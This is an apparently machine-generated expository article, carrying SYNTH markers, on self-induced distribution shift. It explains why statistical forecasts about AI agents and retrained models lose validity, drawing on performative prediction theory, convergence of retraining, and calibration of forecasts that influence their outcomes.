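# Self-induced distribution shift and the validity of statistical forecasts about learning systems

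## What a statistical forecast assumes, and how a learning system can break the assumption

Self-induced distribution shift occurs when a learning system's own predictions, actions or updates change the data it encounters. For example, a video site recommends what its model predicts people will watch, and people come to watch more of it. A coding agent writes itself notes after each job and reads them before the next one. In both cases, an evaluation based on last month's data describes the system under a process that the system has since changed. Most statistical forecasts about AI systems assume no such change, so that future cases come from the same process as the cases already measured.

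Researchers use several names for self-induced distribution shift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls it "auto-induced distributional shift", and other researchers write of "endogenous" shift. The worry is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach changes the economy it describes, which invalidates the forecast.

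### Three failures in 300 trials

Suppose a company tests an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) on 300 jobs, drawn independently from those that customers send. The agent is frozen, meaning its weights, instructions, memory and tools stay the same during the test. The agent fails three of the jobs. The best estimate of its failure rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

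That interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the failure rates that would not make the result surprising. If the true rate were 2.9%, 300 jobs would produce between eight and nine failures on average, and three or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. If the true rate were 0.2%, three or more failures would be just as rare. The interval runs between these two rates. The usual shortcut, which treats the observed proportion as if it followed a bell curve, gives −0.1% to 2.1% for the same data, which includes impossible negative rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the shortcut on simulated tests of language models where they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, the shortcut's "95%" intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

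The calculation used only two numbers, 3 and 300, and is valid only if every trial had the same chance of failure and no trial's result affected another's. For the interval to apply to trial 301 as well, the agent must be the same, the job must come from the same stream, and whoever decides what counts as a failure must apply the same standard.

That last condition is easy to forget. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied a deployed agent that conducts job interviews by video. Two human reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's improvement between March and August (0.53). When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores flattened even though the agent was improving.

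Independence can also fail in ordinary ways. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, several questions about one passage of text tend to go right or wrong together. If the 300 jobs were 30 batches of ten near-identical ones, three failures might be a single mistake counted three times. The forecast also depends on what the 300 jobs represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the wider population are larger because they allow for chance in which questions got into the test, but they do not allow for changes in the population itself.

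If the agent updates after trial 300, the interval is still a correct statement about the old agent, but applying it to the new one requires a premise about how far an update can move the failure rate. The 300 trials cannot provide that premise, because none of them contains an update. The new agent may well be better, but "0.2% to 2.9%" no longer measures how unsure the company should be about the failure rate.

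A change in how customers use the agent can make the forecast wrong in a similar way. Suppose 90% of the jobs are easy and fail 0.5% of the time, while 10% are hard and fail 5.5% of the time, for an overall failure rate of 1%. Customers come to trust the agent and send it harder work, until half the jobs are hard. The failure rate is now 3%, just outside the interval, even though nobody has changed the agent.

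Real users change in roughly this way. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. According to a summary of Anthropic's research that the investment association CFA UK reposted, new users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Neither figure shows how much of the change the agent itself caused.

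### Exchangeability, calibration and coverage

Statisticians call data independent and identically distributed when each case is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. A forecast about the next case can rely on a weaker assumption, exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if its joint probability distribution stays the same under every reordering (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. If 301 exchangeable trials contain four failures, the chance that the last trial is a failure is 4 in 301, about 1.3%, because each position is equally likely to hold a failure. Conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's past errors into prediction sets, requires only exchangeability for its basic guarantee.

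A process with feedback can still be exchangeable. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. Each draw makes its colour more likely on the next, so early luck compounds. Yet red-then-blue and blue-then-red both have probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and reordering a longer sequence doesn't change its probability either. After 300 draws, three of them red, the urn holds four red balls among 302. The next draw is red with probability 1.3%, so the observed frequency of 1% is still a good guide.

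When an agent learns from its mistakes, its failures cluster in the early trials. The order of the trials is then informative, and the average over the whole record overstates future failures. Discrediting a forecast therefore requires showing that the system's influence on its own data makes the order of the cases matter, not just that the influence exists.

Calibration and coverage also describe how good a forecast is. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the events they put at 30% happen. Someone who says "1%" before every job is calibrated if one job in a hundred fails, even if they cannot tell a risky job from a safe one. Coverage is the share of cases in which a range or set contains the true answer. For the interval above, 95% means that if we repeated the 300-job test many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals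 would contain the true rate.

Coverage is usually an average over cases, so it can hide poor performance on some of them, and it can change when the mix of cases changes. If a method's ranges contain the true outcome for 95% of easy jobs and 45% of hard ones, its coverage is 90% when nine jobs in ten are easy. When half the jobs are hard, its coverage falls to 70%, even though it does as well on each kind of job as before.

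### Changed inputs, changed outcomes

The move from easy to hard jobs is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the relation of inputs to outcomes, P(y | x), does not. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, as when the mix of jobs stays the same but hard jobs begin to fail 15% of the time.

After covariate shift, the old results are still usable, because anyone who knows the new mix can reweight them. For an even mix, half of 0.5% plus half of 5.5% gives 3%. In practice, the 5.5% would be a rough guess, since only about 30 of the 300 trials are hard jobs. Reweighting does not fix concept shift, because the relation in the old data no longer holds.

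Both covariate shift and concept shift can come from outside the system or from the system itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives hospital examples. An ageing population changes the mix of patients regardless of the software. A triage model may cause a covariate shift by changing which patients arrive. A model that flags patients at risk of readmission causes a concept shift if staff follow up with those patients and keep them well, because the same symptoms now lead to a different outcome. A model that predicts death can cause a harmful shift if doctors withdraw treatment from a patient with a poor forecast and the patient dies.

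Whether a shift counts as concept shift depends partly on which variables the model includes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) discusses a bank that charges risky applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default. This is concept shift if the model's only inputs are the applicant's finances. The paper suggests that conditioning the prediction on the interest rate might solve the problem. That would not help with applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better prediction.

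In practice the causes mix. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time t as

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

where θ is the deployed model, D(θ) is the distribution that the model brings about, P_t is a distribution that changes for outside reasons, and α_t is the weight of the outside part. At α_t = 0 the system causes all of the shift, and at α_t = 1 none of it.

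Drift from any source eventually makes a measurement out of date, and Zhang and Esposito estimate how long this takes. Let P₀ be the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation, and let the agent's unexplained drift add q to it every week. They count the evaluation as out of date once the total variance reaches D², where D is a change the firm would care about. This takes (D² − P₀)/q weeks. For the interview agent, they set D to the largest change they saw at a software release and got about five weeks. That estimate is imprecise because a few abrupt jumps largely determine it. It is also not evidence of self-induced shift in particular, since the possible causes include unlogged configuration changes, a vendor altering the underlying model, and a changing pool of candidates.

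Drift that a model causes changes when the model does, unlike drift from outside causes. Snow, for example, falls on the roads whichever crash-prediction model is running, so records of past winters help with forecasts for the next one. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that stronger policies (the rules by which systems pick their actions) may induce larger shifts. If so, a year without large shifts under a weak system is poor evidence about what a strong one will cause.

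Self-induced shift is not inherently bad. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the driver brakes and avoids the collision, so the prediction turns out to be false. A school district that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate, and then helps them, also hopes its predictions will turn out to be false. These cases differ from a news feed that makes its readers more predictable because the change serves the goal people had for the system.

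### Four routes to self-induced shift

A learning system can shift the distribution of its own data if its predictions change outcomes, its policy selects its experience, it chooses its own opponents or tasks, or its updates persist after deployment.

Prediction is called performative when deploying the model changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. For example, when a navigation service reports that a road is quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up. Safety measures can also change the behavior they were designed around. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a controller that has to avoid other moving agents. Engineers record how the other agents behave around it, compute a safety margin from the recordings, and add the margin to the controller. The other agents then react to the more cautious controller, so the recordings no longer describe their behavior.

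A policy selects its own data whenever it decides which cases will have observed outcomes. A bank that lends only to applicants its model approves never finds out whether the rejected ones would have repaid. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) points to systems that choose their next experiment or the next example to label. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes a comparatively mild version, in which the training data determine which inputs the model receives next, while the relation between input and label stays fixed. Even in this version, a designer who synthesises the molecules with the highest predicted scores will tend to pick those whose scores are too high.

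When an agent chooses its own opponents or tasks, its score can be meaningless even if it is perfectly stable. In self-play, an agent trains on games against copies or earlier versions of itself. Against an equal copy, it wins about half of its decisive games, whether it is a beginner or a champion. A learner that always picks tasks it solves half the time also has a flat success rate while the tasks get harder. Some agents write their own tests. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) discusses work by Guo and colleagues in which such agents had to pass an external audit before a new version replaced the old one. This is better than letting the agent grade its own work, but an audit reused on successive proposals needs a separate argument for its validity, because earlier results have shaped the later candidates.

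A continually learning agent keeps changing its weights, memory, instructions or tools while in use, and those changes persist. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how memory can cause harm. The agent stores the jobs that earned good feedback, looks up similar ones later, and copies what worked, including shortcuts that were acceptable only the first time. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) warns that a single wrong entry can affect many later decisions. So the failure rate changes, and the jobs are no longer independent, since 300 jobs that rely on one faulty memory are closer to one trial than to 300. In the experiments of *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents became less safe even though every memory came from a harmless task, and none returned to its initial level of safety. One remedy, in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution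 for Agent Harnesses* (2026), is to freeze the current agent and its proposed successor and run both on fresh, independent trials. This again gives an interval like the one above, valid until the next update.

### Four kinds of forecast

How much a shift undermines a forecast depends on what the forecast predicts. The 300-trial interval predicts the error rate of a system already in place, and it is valid only if the agent, the jobs and the scoring stay the same throughout the forecast period.

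A bank that retrains its lending model every quarter may be less interested in forecasting next quarter's defaults than in forecasting the state reached once lending and retraining have stopped changing each other. That forecast can hold despite a lot of distribution shift along the way, but only if the feedback between lending and retraining eventually settles. A sample from one quarter cannot establish that it will.

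Performance after more training is harder to estimate statistically, because the further-trained system does not exist yet and nobody can sample from it. The evidence is a curve of past scores, each from a different version of the learner and possibly on tasks the learner picked.

The remaining forecast is how often unwanted behaviour will occur later. Tests often find no cases, but zero failures in n independent trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, a rate of 1% is still possible. The interview agent that Zhang and Esposito studied handled between 32,000 and 91,000 interviews a week, so a 1% rate would mean 320 to 910 bad interviews weekly. This bound applies to a frozen agent with unchanging users. If an agent rewrites its own memory, the 300 clean trials set no limit on next month's rate unless something else limits how far the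 agent can change.

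## Theory of retraining: when a model and the data it causes settle down

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a published forecast can still come true when people react to it. Whether a bank's lending and retraining ever stop changing each other is a version of the same question. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that at least one forecast will come true if the reaction is continuous. If publishing a forecast ŷ between 0 and 1 produces the outcome R(ŷ), also between 0 and 1, then the graph of R is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side. The curve must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, at some point.

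This proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but gives no way of reaching it. It also covers only forecasts of a single number, whereas a lending model makes a different prediction for each applicant and gets some of them wrong. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues adapted the idea to such models and studied when ordinary retraining reaches a point where the model and the data it causes agree.

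### Stable models and optimal models

The performative prediction framework replaces the fixed data distribution of ordinary statistics with a distribution map. For each model θ, the map gives D(θ), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying θ. The performative risk of θ is its expected loss on D(θ). A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ).

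Stability is fairly easy to check. One can deploy the model, collect data, fit the best model to them, and see whether it performs better on those data than the model in use. Optimality is harder to check because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, each alternative model has to be judged on the data that deploying it would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised form of retraining called repeated risk minimisation. The institution deploys a model, observes the resulting distribution, fits the best model to it, deploys that one, and so on. A model is stable if this procedure leaves it unchanged.

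Their simplest example is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. To make it concrete, let X be +1 for viewers who tend to like a certain kind of video and −1 for viewers who tend not to, and let Y = 1 mean that the viewer watches. The probability that Y = 1 is

1/2 + μX + εθX

The model predicts 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The viewers' own inclination is μ, and ε is the strength of the feedback, which could arise, for instance, because the site promotes a video to people it expects to watch it. With both set to 0.2, the expected loss of model θ on data produced by model φ is 1/4 − 2θ(0.2 + 0.2φ) + θ².

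Suppose the site starts with θ = 0, which gives everyone a 50% chance. The best fit to the resulting data is θ = 0.2, with an expected loss of 0.21. Once the site deploys that model, the loss falls to 0.194 because viewers have become easier to predict.

| Model | Predicted chance when X = +1 | Actual chance once deployed | Loss expected from data at θ = 0 | Loss once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
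| θ = 0.2 (best fit to the old data) | 70% | 74% | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| θ = 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| θ = 1/3 (optimal) | 83% | 77% | 0.228 | 0.183 |

Ranking these models by their expected loss on the old data gives the wrong order. The optimal model, θ = 1/3, has the worst expected loss on those data, and its probabilities are too extreme even after deployment, but it influences viewers enough to make them more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which lowers the loss on current data, from steering, which changes the data to make them easier to predict. Steering lowers the loss by 0.016 for θ = 0.2 and by 0.044 for θ = 1/3, which more than offsets the latter's worse fit.

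In this example the stable model is also calibrated, since its predicted 75% matches the observed 75%. In general, though, a stable model can be badly calibrated if no model of its type fits the data well. Whether prediction sets keep their coverage at a stable point needs a separate argument.

Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. The distance to the stable value of 0.25 shrinks fivefold each round, and the error in the forecast loss shrinks with it. An estimate from the θ = 0 data overstates the loss of θ = 0.2 by 0.016. An estimate from the θ = 0.2 data overstates the loss of θ = 0.24 by about 0.004, and a round later the error is below 0.001. So an ordinary estimate from last round's data becomes accurate again near the stable point, even though the feedback has not weakened.

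### Why retraining can converge

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model under conditions on the loss and the distribution map:

- The loss is strongly convex with constant γ. As the model moves away from the best fit, the slope of the loss grows by at least γ per unit of distance.
- The loss is smooth with constant β. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most β.
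- The distribution map has sensitivity ε. Changing the model by one unit moves the distribution by at most ε in earth mover's distance, which is the average distance one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The sensitivity is below the ratio of strong convexity to smoothness: ε < γ/β.

To see why, suppose two models are a distance r apart. Their data differ by at most εr, so the slope of the expected loss at any given point differs by at most βεr between the two datasets. The slope on the second dataset is zero at that dataset's best fit, so the slope on the first dataset there is at most βεr. The slope on the first dataset grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from its best fit, so the two best fits are at most (εβ/γ)r apart.

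The factor εβ/γ is often written ρ. If ρ is below 1, the update is a contraction, meaning that each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, so retraining converges to the same model from every starting point. For the coin, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so ρ = 0.2, which is the fivefold shrinkage above.

Convergence can still be slow. At ρ = 0.2, three rounds of retraining are enough to cut the distance to the stable model a hundredfold. At ρ = 0.99, it may take 459 rounds, or almost nine years of weekly retraining. Knowing only that the process converges therefore does little to help someone forecast next year.

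The theorem also assumes that the institution sees the whole distribution after each deployment. With finite samples, the original proof guarantees only that retraining gets close to the stable model and stays there, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables in each data point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later improvement, a proof that stochastic gradient descent also converges when ε < γ/β. Here, the method updates the model on one data point per deployment, and the expected squared distance from the stable model falls roughly in proportion to 1/k after k steps.

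For a less artificial test, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank using records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset. The simulated applicants could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could alter little and diverged when they could alter a lot. They also tried taking a single gradient step per round, for which the theory has a stricter condition. None of their settings met that condition, but the method still converged in those where applicants could alter less. The guarantees are worst-case, so a system that doesn't meet their conditions may still settle.

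### When retraining never settles

Convergence can fail because no stable model exists. Suppose a model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is always 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and always 1 otherwise. The best fit to a run of zeros is 0, which makes every outcome 1. The best fit to a run of ones is 1, which makes every outcome 0. Retraining therefore alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and each forecast fitted to the last round's data is off by 1, the largest possible error.

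The distribution map in this example has a sudden jump, which the theorem's smoothness assumption rules out. Farina and Perdomo argue in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) that such jumps are common in practice, because doctors and schools often intervene when a predicted risk crosses a cutoff. This is a good objection to the assumption, but the jump is in how each individual is treated. If scores are spread evenly across a large population, a small change in the model moves only a few people across the cutoff, so the population's distribution may change gradually, though perhaps still too fast to satisfy ε < γ/β.

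Retraining can also fail to converge under very weak feedback if the loss is not strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues take the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y be εθ. If θ is positive, the best fit to the resulting data is −1, and if θ is negative, it is 1. The only stable model is 0, and retraining from any other starting point ends up alternating between −1 and 1, however small ε is. Adding a penalty on large parameters restores strong convexity, but according to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), a penalty heavy enough to force convergence can also remove the equilibria of interest.

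Their main result is that even when a stable model exists, it can be hard to find. When ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This holds even for a quadratic loss and a distribution that shifts linearly with the model. They also prove, without any unproven assumption about computation, that every algorithm needs exponentially many rounds of fitting in the worst case. Replacing naive retraining with a cleverer procedure therefore would not remove the difficulty above ρ = 1.

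### A stable model can be the worst one

If retraining converges, it converges to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the coin, this bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083. The bound is less reassuring when L is large, because it may then be wider than the whole range of possible models.

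Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all. A model with parameter θ always produces the data point z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If ε is above γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² is negative and the risk is highest at θ = 0, the only stable model. Retraining converges to this model if ε is also below γ/β.

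Suppose, for example, that β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, that θ stays between −1 and 1, and that 1 is added to the loss to keep it positive. The model θ = 1 has a loss of 0.75. The best fit to its data is θ = 0.75, with an expected loss of 0.72, but after deployment the loss is 0.86. The next round moves the model to 0.56 and the loss to 0.92, and the process ends at θ = 0 with a loss of 1. At every step the new model is better than the old one on the available data, but it does worse once deployed because it changes the data, and retraining does not account for that change.

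At the end of this process, last round's data predict the next round's loss perfectly, even though the system performs as badly as it can. This is why Miller and colleagues compare stable models to echo chambers.

To avoid this outcome, an institution has to anticipate its own influence. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution map, then minimising the performative risk that the estimate implies. They also show that if ε is at most γ/(2β) and the map satisfies a further regularity condition, the performative risk is convex, so standard search methods can find the optimum. For some families of shift, such as outcomes that move in proportion to θ, the risk can be convex however strong the feedback is.

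### Environments that remember or drift

The basic framework assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, but a real population's response also depends on its past. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next distribution depends on both the deployed model and the current distribution. An equilibrium is then a model and a distribution such that deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged, and the model is the best fit for that distribution.

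Retraining converges to such a pair if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits how strongly the next distribution responds to the current one as well as to the model. This condition is stricter than the one without memory. In their example, the outcome d changes to 1 + εd + εθ each round. Retraining sets θ to the last outcome, so the gap between successive models is multiplied by 2ε each round. At ε = 0.6, the gap grows by 20% a round and the outcomes rise without limit. Without the memory term εd, the gap would shrink by 40% a round and the model would settle at 2.5.

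Memory makes the population's response build up over successive rounds. If the institution holds one model fixed until the population settles, the long-run sensitivity can be as high as ε/(1 − ε), which is 1.5 for ε = 0.6. A test soon after a release would miss most of this. Brown and colleagues also consider a population that moves a fraction δ of the way towards its eventual response each round. If δ is 0.1, only 10% of the shift is visible after one round and about 65% after ten, so an early evaluation could greatly understate the system's influence.

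Different people may also react at different speeds. Brown and colleagues adapted the credit simulation so that one group of applicants responded to the current model, another to the previous one, and a third to the one before that. The model settled sooner when it was retrained every round, but it needed fewer retrainings when each one waited for all three groups to catch up. At the weaker settings, accuracy levelled off well before the model stopped changing, so a flat accuracy curve is poor evidence that feedback is no longer changing the model.

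Lee and Zrnic find that outside influences have two opposing effects on retraining. If a fraction α of the data comes from a source that the model can't affect, the contraction factor falls from ρ to (1 − α)ρ. The basic theorem doesn't guarantee that a system with ρ = 1.2 will converge. If a quarter of its data is independent of the model, however, the factor is 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1. But when the outside source changes, so does the stable model. The total excess loss of retraining relative to the stable models is then at most a constant times the distance from the first model to the first stable model plus the total distance the stable model moves. A forecast of where retraining will end up therefore also requires a forecast of the outside source.

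### Stability of a mixture

Most of these results restrict how people may respond to a model. Farina and Perdomo removed this restriction by changing what has to be stable. Their proof uses online learning, in which a learner picks a model each round and then sees that round's data. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round tends to zero on any sequence of data, even if an opponent chooses the data after seeing the model.

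Such an algorithm produces T models, and a mixture can pick one of them at random for each new case. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is performatively stable to within the regret divided by T, for any distribution map. In their proof, each round's data are a fresh draw from the distribution that the current model produces, so the difference between observed and expected losses averages out to zero. This leaves only the average regret, which the algorithm keeps small.

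The mixture's advantage or disadvantage relative to any single replacement converges when judged on the pooled data that the mixture produces, but the last model in the sequence need not be stable. The basic bound holds on average over possible samples. A version that holds with high probability has an extra error term that shrinks like 1/√T.

The example that alternated between 0 and 1 shows how weak this kind of convergence can be. If the learner starts from 0 and retrains on all past data instead of only the latest round, its models are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. The mixture becomes stable, and in this case nearly optimal too. Yet the outcomes never settle, because every model at 1/2 produces all zeros and every model just below 1/2 produces all ones. A forecast that half of all outcomes will be 1 is therefore good for the long run but useless for any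 particular round.

Farina and Perdomo extend the result to several learners that share an environment. An earlier theorem for that setting required the square root of the sum of the learners' squared ρ values to be below 1. If each learner has ρ = 0.3, that condition holds for at most eleven learners. The no-regret argument has no such limit. It also covers environments with arbitrary memory, but there it guarantees only that no single fixed model would have done better on the data that actually arose, and a different model might have led to different data.

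Retraining can require more deployments than is practical. For gradient descent on a convex loss, the error bound after T deployments falls like 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many deployments, and a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a method that needs roughly d·log(1/tolerance) deployments for a model with d parameters. This is a large saving for a credit score with ten parameters, but not for a neural network with billions. They also prove that in the worst case no method can do much better when the tolerance is small.

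The same paper shows that averaging the parameters of the models in its mixture gives a single stable model if the loss and the distribution map meet the original conditions and ρ is at most 1. This includes ρ = 1, where plain retraining can fail.

### Deep networks and unknown sensitivities

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters, so neither the original theorem nor the mixture results apply to it directly. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by working with the network's predictions. Squared error, for example, is strongly convex in the prediction even when it is not convex in the parameters. Measuring sensitivity in terms of predictions is also natural, since people usually react to what a model predicts and not to its parameters.

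In exchange, they need a stricter limit on how the data can shift, measured by the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is finite only if no model's data include cases that would be impossible under another model. That condition seems reasonable for users who reword a rejected post, as in the simulations by Mofakhami and colleagues, but it rules out people inventing a tactic that no one would have used before. Even when the condition holds, the theorem assumes that each round of training finds the best possible network. If the set of functions that the network can represent is not convex, the theorem guarantees convergence only to a small neighbourhood of a stable model.

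*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that reusing data from earlier deployments slightly extends the range in which retraining converges. Training on the two most recent deployments instead of only the latest multiplies the contraction bound by √3/2, or about 0.87, so the limit on the quantity that had to stay below 1 rises to about 1.15. Using more than five deployments gives a weaker guarantee than using only the latest.

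Practitioners usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which may not find the best fit. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) proves convergence in this case to a weaker kind of equilibrium, where the average gradient on the data the model causes is zero. At such a point, small updates stop changing the model on average. A substantially different network might still do better on the same data, and a fresh training run might find it.

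Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning also fits the framework. The policy is the model, and the data are the states it visits and the actions it takes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof by Mandal and colleagues that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the rules by which the environment changes depend weakly enough on the policy. As with the retraining results above, applying this one requires knowing how strong that dependence is.

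Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. Comparing the data from two deployed models gives the size of the response for that pair, but sensitivity is the largest response per unit of change over all pairs, including models that no one has deployed. Past deployments can therefore show that the feedback is too strong for the theorem to apply, but not that it is weak enough.

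## Theory of valid forecasts: calibration and coverage when the forecast changes the outcome

A forecaster who doesn't know how strongly people will react can still aim for probabilities that stay calibrated, or ranges that keep their coverage, even though the forecasts influence the data. This is a more modest goal than a stable model. Economists disagreed about whether a public forecast could be correct at all.

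### The old dispute

Morgenstern thought it was generally impossible to forecast an outcome correctly when people react to the forecast, and in 1928 he illustrated the point with Sherlock Holmes. Holmes takes the train to Dover with Moriarty in pursuit. If Holmes expects Moriarty to look for him in Dover, he should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can foresee this and stop there too, in which case Holmes should go on to Dover, and so on. Any definite forecast of where Holmes gets off fails once both men hear it.

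The fixed-point argument of 1954 shows that at least one published forecast can come true even when people react to it, provided their reactions are continuous. Grunberg and Modigliani applied it to the price of a commodity, which depends on the price suppliers expect, and Simon applied it to election polls. Suppose that a candidate would get 56% of the vote without a published forecast, and that each percentage point by which a forecast exceeds 50% lowers the candidate's share by 0.4 points, because some voters favour the underdog. Publishing a forecast of 56% would then lead to a result of 53.6%, while publishing 54.3% would lead to a result that matches the forecast.

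Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the pollster has to know the whole reaction to the poll, including how far voters believe it. A pollster who thinks the underdog effect is half as strong as it is will publish 55% and see 54%, which is still a smaller error than ignoring the effect would produce. Grunberg and Modigliani therefore seem too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulty lies in making a correct private forecast, one that nobody publishes.

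Palacio-Vera also studied a model in which people revise their expectations after each mistake. In this model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough hermits and a correct private forecast is possible, a correct public forecast is also possible, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a correct public forecast can exist even when a correct private one does not. For example, a public forecast of a bank run can cause the run it predicts.

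Even elections do not strictly meet the continuity condition, because votes are whole numbers and so the vote share changes in steps. But if no step is larger than 0.1 points, some forecast will be right to within 0.1 points. Large steps occur when many people react at the same cutoff, or when there are only two choices, as for Holmes. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

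### Passing a chosen list of tests

Suppose a school tutors every pupil whose predicted risk of failing is at least 50%. Tutored pupils always pass and the others always fail, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But if the software announces 49% or 51% with equal probability, half the pupils fail and the average forecast is 50%. The forecasts are then correct on average, even though each one is still wrong by 51 points.

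Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that randomised forecasts can pass much more demanding tests than this one, and that an efficient algorithm can find them however outcomes react. Let x be what the forecaster knows about a case, p the announced probability and y the outcome. A test is a function c(x, p) that gives each case a weight between −1 and 1. A forecaster is performatively multicalibrated, to within a tolerance ε, if

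|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

for every test c on a chosen list, where the average is over the outcomes that the forecasts themselves bring about. If c is always 1, the test compares the average forecast with the overall frequency. If c is 1 for pupils from one district and 0 for everyone else, it makes the same comparison for that district. Other tests can give more weight to high forecasts than to low ones.

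One of the algorithms Perdomo uses is K29, which Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For each possible forecast p, it adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases whose features and forecast are similar to the new case's features and p. A positive sum means that its forecasts in similar cases were too low on average. K29 announces a p for which the sum is zero. If there is no such p, it announces 1 if the sum is positive for every p and 0 if the sum is negative for every p.

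If the overall average is the only test, all past cases count equally, and K29 alternates between 100% and 0% in the school example. Each pupil with a 100% forecast of failure gets tutoring and passes, and each pupil with a 0% forecast fails. Every forecast is as wrong as possible, but the average forecast matches the failure rate of 50%. A test that gives more weight to high forecasts would detect the error, and adding it to the list of tests would change K29's forecasts.

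The guarantee holds because K29 chooses p so that, whatever the outcome, the next error cannot add to the accumulated error in its current direction. The squared size of the accumulated error therefore grows by at most a constant each round, and the average error shrinks like 1/√n after n rounds. This is true even if an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. To forecast future cases, Perdomo uses a random mixture of the n forecasting rules from the training period, like Farina and Perdomo's stable mixtures.

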